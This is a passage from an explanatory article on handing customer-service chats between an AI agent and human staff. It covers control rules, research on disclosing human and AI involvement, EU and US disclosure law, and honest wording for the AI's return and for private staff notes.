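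Timers are harder to judge because they fix one failure but risk another. Suppose that in 100 takeovers, 10 employees leave without handing the chat back, and 6 others write nothing for ten minutes because they are on the phone with the carrier. A ten-minute timer would return the 10 abandoned chats to the agent, but it would also bring the agent into 6 chats that an employee is still handling. The software could instead ask the employee after ten minutes whether she is still there, and reassign the chat only if she doesn't answer within two minutes. This would mean sending 16 short questions, and should prevent most of the 6 collisions. When the software does reassign a chat, everyone should be able to see the change, and after an emotional escalation the chat should go to another employee instead of the agent.

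The same kind of version check that protects Maya's bill can stop a reply the agent is already writing when Dana takes over. The software numbers each period of control and sends a draft only if control hasn't changed hands since the agent began it. If the agent starts its refusal in period 7 and Dana's takeover begins period 8, the software discards the refusal. It has to check the number and send the message in a single step, or Dana could take over between the two. The rule should also apply to Dana. If she hands back control and then presses "send" on a half-finished message, the software should have her confirm whether she wants to take over again. If replies appear word by word, Maya may already have read half a sentence, so Dana needs to see that half.

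The evidence for these remedies differs:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One holder of control | Two replies or none | Inferred from flight 140 |
| Visible state | Wrong expectations | Rushby's check with a simulated pilot. Real pilots missed some changes on their displays |
| Confirmed handback | Silence, unnoticed return | Inferred from cockpit practice |
| No silent timed return | Unnoticed return | Inferred from pilots' trouble with automatic mode changes |
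| Cancelled drafts | Two replies | Follows from the rule itself. Respond.io has built a stop button but gives no figures |

None of this evidence measures how the remedies affect customers in a chat. The cancellation rule needs the least testing because it blocks outdated drafts as long as the software applies it correctly, while the other remedies depend on what people notice and remember.

An operator can use staged chats to test whether employees lose track of who is in control, much as Sarter and Woods tested pilots. A tester plays the customer, waits until the employee has closed the window, and then writes again. The operator records who replies, how long it takes and whether two replies arrive. It is better to watch what the employee does and ask her afterwards what she had expected, because asking during the chat who will answer next would remind her to check. Sarter and Woods raised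 the same objection to pausing a simulation to question pilots.

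## What should the user be told when the AI returns?

When Dana hands the chat back, her screen can show that the agent is answering again, but Maya sees only the conversation. She has just spent five minutes talking to a person, so she may well assume that the next message comes from Dana too. The shop told her at the start that she was chatting with an AI, but that notice stopped being accurate when Dana joined.

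*Frontline encounters of the AI kind* (Robinson, Orsingher and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "counterfeit service encounter" for one in which a customer or an employee doesn't know that the other party is an AI. The framework covers encounters between two parties, so it doesn't deal with a chat in which the speaker changes. Maya's mistake is also narrower, because she knows that the shop uses an AI and is wrong only about who wrote the latest message.

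### One voice or a label on every speaker

The shop could write to Maya as a single speaker, so she never has to think about who is typing. She wants a washing machine, and the shop is responsible for what it tells her, whoever typed it. Notices about changes of speaker interrupt the conversation, and people stop reading notices they see too often.

Telling customers that they are dealing with an AI can also cost the shop money. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier experiments. In a field experiment by Luo and others, customers bought less when they knew they were talking to a chatbot, because they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. In an online experiment by Castelo and others, customers rated the service lower because they saw the chatbot as a way to cut costs.

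The alternative is to label every message with its speaker, because the same sentence can mean different things depending on who wrote it. If Dana writes that the fee is back on the bill, the shop has changed its mind, but if the agent writes it, the agent has probably missed something and Maya should object. If Maya later learns that the agent wrote a message she thought was Dana's, she may also trust Dana's real promises less.

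Google's *Handoff from bot to live agent*, a developer guide for a business chat service the company has since closed, describes how such labels can work. Each message could carry a "BOT" or "HUMAN" tag that users saw in the conversation. The software announced when an employee joined and left, and every message after she left carried the "BOT" tag again.

The two approaches are easier to combine than they seem. As in the first approach, the agent should treat Dana's promises as the shop's own and continue without starting over. It can still make clear to Maya that it isn't Dana by putting a small label above each message, which would hardly interrupt her. The more serious objections to labels are that they might create work for staff or put customers off.

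### An experiment with 8,966 telecom customers

Gnewuch and colleagues worked with a multinational telecommunications company whose chat service introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". A program tried to identify what each customer message was about. If its confidence score was above 0.95, it sent a prepared answer. Otherwise, an employee confirmed the program's suggested answer, edited it or wrote a new one. Employees stepped in during 60.8% of the chats. Before the experiment, the company had never told customers that employees were involved.

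Over two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four groups. The first group was told at the start that a human colleague would read and answer a message if the chatbot didn't know the answer. The second was told only when an employee stepped in, through a notice that the chatbot was passing the question to a human colleague. The third group got both notices. The fourth got neither, and saw "Currently looking for an answer to your question" while an employee worked on their question.

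| Average | No notice | Notice at the start | Notice at step-in | Both notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per customer message | 7.12 | 8.75 | 7.21 | 8.90 |
| Function words, such as "the" or "with" | 35.0% | 39.9% | 35.7% | 39.4% |
| Employee replies per chat | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Employee response time per chat, in minutes | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

Customers who knew from the start that a person might read their messages wrote 23% more words per message. They also used more function words, which suggests they wrote full sentences instead of keywords such as "wrong bill". Gnewuch and colleagues argue that the program recognised such messages less often and passed more of them to employees. Employees sent 38% to 70% more replies per chat to these customers than to customers who got no notice. The paper's rough estimate of the increase in staffing costs is also 38% to 70%.

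This explanation fits the notice at the start better than the notice at step-in. Customers who got only the step-in notice wrote barely more words than those who got no notice, yet employees sent them 38% more replies. In the paper's statistical model, which accounts for the type of request and other factors, the step-in notice did change customers' writing style, but less than half as much as the notice at the start (coefficients of 0.066 and 0.143). That seems too small to explain all the extra work. The researchers also randomised the notices but not the writing style, so customers with harder problems may have both written longer messages and needed more help.

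Chats lasted about a minute longer with either notice. Customers who got the notice at the start asked for an employee more often, although only 3.3% of all chats contained such a request. Their messages were also slightly more negative. The notices did not significantly affect how well the chat solved the customer's problem.

The experiment comes close to a study of repeated handbacks. The program always got the first chance to answer, even right after an employee had replied, so it could take over again with the customer's next message. But the notices covered only the employee's part in the chat, so customers could infer the program's return only from the absence of a new notice about a human colleague. When Sarter and Woods removed a symbol from pilots' main display, some pilots took minutes to notice, and a missing sentence in a chat is probably no easier to spot.

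### Do customers mistake the program for a person?

A second experiment suggests that a step-in notice can make it unclear who is speaking. Gnewuch and colleagues had 288 people contact a chat service about an unexpectedly high phone bill. This time a program wrote every message, and it paused for 50 seconds after the step-in notice, as if an employee were typing.

Afterwards, participants rated their direct counterpart on a scale from 1 (automated chatbot) to 7 (human employee). The average was 2.24 without a notice, 2.53 with the notice at the start, 3.16 with the step-in notice and 3.27 with both. Every group's average was closer to "chatbot", but one sentence about a human colleague made the counterpart seem more human, and no later message told participants that the colleague had gone. Maya has better reason to be confused, because she did talk to an employee.

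The notices again led people to write more, with 12.3 words per message when they saw both notices and 7.1 when they saw none. This was partly because participants who knew about employees worried more about making a good impression. Most participants said they would want to know if employees were involved. Some said they would feel fooled, and trust the company less, if they found out later.

The extra work for staff would probably be smaller today. The 2019 program matched messages to prepared answers and worked better with keywords. A language model can handle "Hello, I think my bill is wrong, can you help me?" and may get more information from it than from "wrong bill". Gnewuch and colleagues acknowledged that the effect might fade as chatbots improved. Some of the effect could remain, because customers who know that a person is available may ask for one.

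Even if this drawback remains, it is a weak argument against a notice at the handback. Maya has just spoken to an employee, so telling her that the agent is back reveals nothing new about the staff. The notice may even reduce her effort, since she no longer has to worry about what Dana thinks of her messages.

### Sympathy from a machine

The notice could still put Maya off, especially if she was upset. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied replies to complaints about online food delivery in *When customers know it's AI*. They started with 18 real complaints and the merchants' responses from delivery platforms in China and the UK. Participants rated replies to routine and emotional complaints before and after learning whether a person or an AI had written each reply.

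Participants considered the AI competent at routine problems. When the complaint was emotional, its human-sounding language put them off because they thought the empathy was fake, especially once they knew an AI had written it. People who knew generative AI well were more critical. The participants were judging written replies, so the results may not apply exactly to someone making their own complaint.

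Participants in this experiment read the sympathetic words first and learned later that a machine had written them. Maya would have the same experience if the agent wrote, "I'm so sorry, I know how stressful this must be for you," and she then noticed that Dana had left. The agent should therefore identify itself before it says anything else, and avoid claiming feelings. It can still acknowledge that the delivery is late and that this is the shop's fault. If Maya is still angry, Dana should stay in the conversation.

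Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot doesn't always do harm. According to the summary by Gnewuch and colleagues, Mozafari and others found that disclosure made customers less likely to stay with a company when the service was critical to them, but more likely to stay when the service had failed. Grimes and others found that people expect less of a conversation when they know they are talking to a chatbot, so the chatbot can more easily exceed their expectations. Maya's agent has already failed her once, so being open about its return might help it.

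Neither the seven earlier studies in that summary nor the two experiments by Gnewuch and colleagues varied what customers learned when a chatbot returned after an employee had stepped in. The advice below on how to word the notice therefore relies on related evidence.

### Does one notice at the start satisfy the law?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must inform users when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, explains that an amendment in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not postpone this duty.

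The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The duty falls on the shop if it built its agent in-house, and normally on the vendor if the shop uses a vendor's finished product. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

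The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the Commission's interpretation of the article, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it with authority. They say that one prominent notice before the first interaction will probably be enough in most cases. But periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier contexts such as complaints handling, and Maya is complaining about a late delivery.

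The guidelines also set two duties that matter more for the handback. The system must say it is an AI when a user asks, and when the conversation suggests that she is probably confused about this. If Maya writes "Thanks, Dana" to the agent, that is good evidence that she is confused. In services that mix AI and human answers, the duty to disclose applies to the individual messages that the AI generated. It doesn't apply to an AI draft if an employee who is the customer's main contact properly reviews it and sends it herself.

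For voice calls, the European Commission suggests reminders where appropriate, especially after an interruption or when the AI's role changes. It says a vague term such as "assistant" is not enough on its own. It also warns against giving so many notices that users start to ignore them.

The guidelines have no specific rule for an AI that returns after an employee, but taken together they make it risky to rely on the first notice in a chat like Maya's. It would be much safer to label each AI message and include one clear sentence when the AI returns. Article 50 doesn't require the shop to label Dana as human, but Maya can hardly make sense of the AI's label if Dana's messages look the same.

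In the United States, the rules differ by state. California's "BOT bill" of 2018 prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Gnewuch and colleagues note that the law covers only the chatbot's identity, not whether a company must reveal the employees behind it. Disclosing the bot protects the company from liability, so a notice at the start of the conversation probably still applies when the bot returns, unless it returns under an employee's name.

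Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses to tell a consumer that she is dealing with generative AI if she clearly asks, with stricter rules for some licensed professions. The answer has to be true when she asks, so an earlier notice doesn't replace it. Maine's 2025 law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing she is dealing with a human, unless they clearly notify her. In Maine, a notice given before Dana joined might not be enough, because a reasonable consumer could think that Dana is still writing. None of the three laws has a specific rule for the handback. States change these laws often, so operators should check the current text.

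### What the AI companies' rules add

Anthropic's constitution lets an operator give Claude another name and personality. But Claude should not deceive users into thinking they are talking with a human, or ever deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if the operator instructs it to. It also shouldn't create false impressions with statements that are technically true. If Maya writes "Thanks, Dana" and the agent answers "You're welcome!", the reply isn't literally false, but it confirms her mistaken belief that she is talking with Dana.

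OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says that by default a model shouldn't mislead users by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. If Maya is deciding whether to rely on an answer, knowing whether a person or the AI wrote it can change her understanding in this way. An explicit instruction can override the Model Spec's default, so the shop should also check its own instructions for lines such as "Sign every message as the service team".

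An agent may also be mistaken for Dana by accident. If the software has stored her messages under the agent's label, the agent may write "As I promised you earlier" or copy her signature. The software should therefore add the speaker label itself, based on its record of who is in control, so that the label is correct even if the model misattributes earlier messages.

### Three opening messages

Suppose Dana has handed the chat back and Maya has asked, "So what happens now?" An agent that follows the one-voice approach could write:

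> We're arranging your delivery for Thursday before noon, and I'll message you here when the carrier confirms the slot. We've removed the 30 euro delivery fee, so your total is now 499 euros.

This message is accurate and answers the question, but Maya will probably think Dana wrote it. If Maya then asks for "the other thing we discussed on the phone", the agent will have to explain that it isn't Dana, and Maya may wonder which of the earlier messages Dana wrote.

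A company that cares mainly about its legal duty might prefer this:

> You are now chatting with our AI system. The employee has left the conversation. AI answers may contain errors. How can I help you today?

Maya now knows who is speaking but not whether Dana's promises still count. The warning about errors makes this worse, because the same system refused to refund her fee ten minutes ago. In its last sentence, the AI also asks her to start over, although she has just asked a clear question.

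A better message combines the two:

> This is the shop's AI agent again. Dana has left the chat, but what she agreed with you still stands. She is arranging your delivery for Thursday before noon, and I'll message you here when the carrier confirms the slot. You don't owe the 30 euro delivery fee. If you tell me you'd like to talk to a person again, I'll ask Dana or a colleague to join.

The agent says who is speaking, what still applies, what happens next and how to reach a person. It calls itself an "AI agent" because "assistant" could mean an employee. It says "again" to remind Maya that she has talked to it before and doesn't need to introduce herself. The agent should repeat only what it can confirm about the promise. If Thursday is in doubt, it has to say so in this message instead of repeating that everything still stands.

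It seems wise for the agent to offer Maya a human employee before it fails her a second time, even if the offer seems likely to create extra work. In a scenario experiment by Huang and Dootson, which Gnewuch and colleagues also summarize, customers became more aggressive when they learned only after a chatbot's failure that they could reach an employee. Those who had known beforehand reacted better. The offer has to be realistic, so outside working hours the agent should say when somebody will be available.

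This message is fairly long, but Maya needs all of it only once. Later messages can rely on the "AI agent" label. If the chat window shows that label above the message and a line saying that Dana has left, the agent can skip the introduction and start with the delivery, which is what Maya asked about. In a text message or a phone call, it has to introduce itself in words.

### When to announce the return

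Maya learns of the change slightly late, even from a perfect reply, because she wrote "So what happens now?" believing that Dana would read it. She might have written something different to a machine. For instance, she might have mentioned an illness to explain why Thursday suits her, thinking that only Dana would see it. The software should announce the change as soon as it happens, with a line such as "Dana has left. The shop's AI agent will answer your next message."

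Better still, Dana could announce the AI's return herself: "I'm handing you back to our AI agent now. It knows about the fee and the delivery, and you can ask for me if anything goes wrong." Maya has reason to believe this because it comes from the person who made the promises. Dana should send the message only after the software has confirmed the handback.

If a timer brought the agent back, the agent shouldn't say Dana handed over the chat, because she didn't. It could write, "Dana hasn't replied for a while, so I'm answering again. I'm the shop's AI agent." If the software has asked Dana's team to follow up, the agent can add that. On a phone call, giving the AI a different voice would help, but the European Commission doesn't consider sounds alone sufficient, so the agent should still say it's an AI.

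The agent doesn't need to announce every intervention. If Dana only approved a refund in the background, Maya was talking to the agent the whole time, and "Your refund has gone through" is enough. If Maya asks who approved the refund, the agent should not claim to have made the decision alone.

An answer that Dana writes under the agent's name is more troublesome. Article 50 doesn't prohibit this, because it requires disclosure only of AI, but most participants in the second experiment wanted to be told about employees. The simplest solution is to send Dana's answer under her own label. If the shop doesn't do that and Maya asks whether a person wrote the answer, the agent should say yes if it knows that one did, and otherwise say that it can't tell.

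### Dana's private note

The agent doesn't have to tell Maya everything it received at the handback. Dana's instruction not to offer vouchers is an internal note, and a company may keep such notes private, as it does its staff manual. The message about the agent's return can leave the instruction out, because Maya hasn't asked about vouchers and doesn't need it to understand what happens next.

If she does ask for a voucher, the agent could write:

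> I can't offer you a voucher. If you'd like to discuss compensation with a person, I can pass your request to Dana's team.

The agent shouldn't write "The shop doesn't give vouchers" unless that is true. "I've checked and you don't qualify" would be worse, because the agent would be inventing both a check and a rule. It also shouldn't say that it would love to help if only it could.

Maya may then ask, "Did Dana tell you not to give me one?" The agent can't say no, but it could answer, "I can't share the staff's internal notes, but I can pass your question on to Dana." Maya may guess that there is a note. The agent has to accept that, because only a lie would remove the suspicion. To avoid giving anything away, it can use the same answer whenever a customer asks about internal notes, whether or not there are any.

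Even if Dana's note asks the agent not to mention that Thursday isn't booked yet, the agent must warn Maya before she plans around it. It can say "The carrier hasn't confirmed Thursday yet" without revealing the note.

Employees should write notes that the agent can follow without deceiving anyone. For example, they can write "Offer no vouchers" instead of "Tell her we've run out of vouchers", which would make the agent lie. In the EU, Maya can also request a copy of the personal data the shop holds about her, which may include what Dana wrote in the note.
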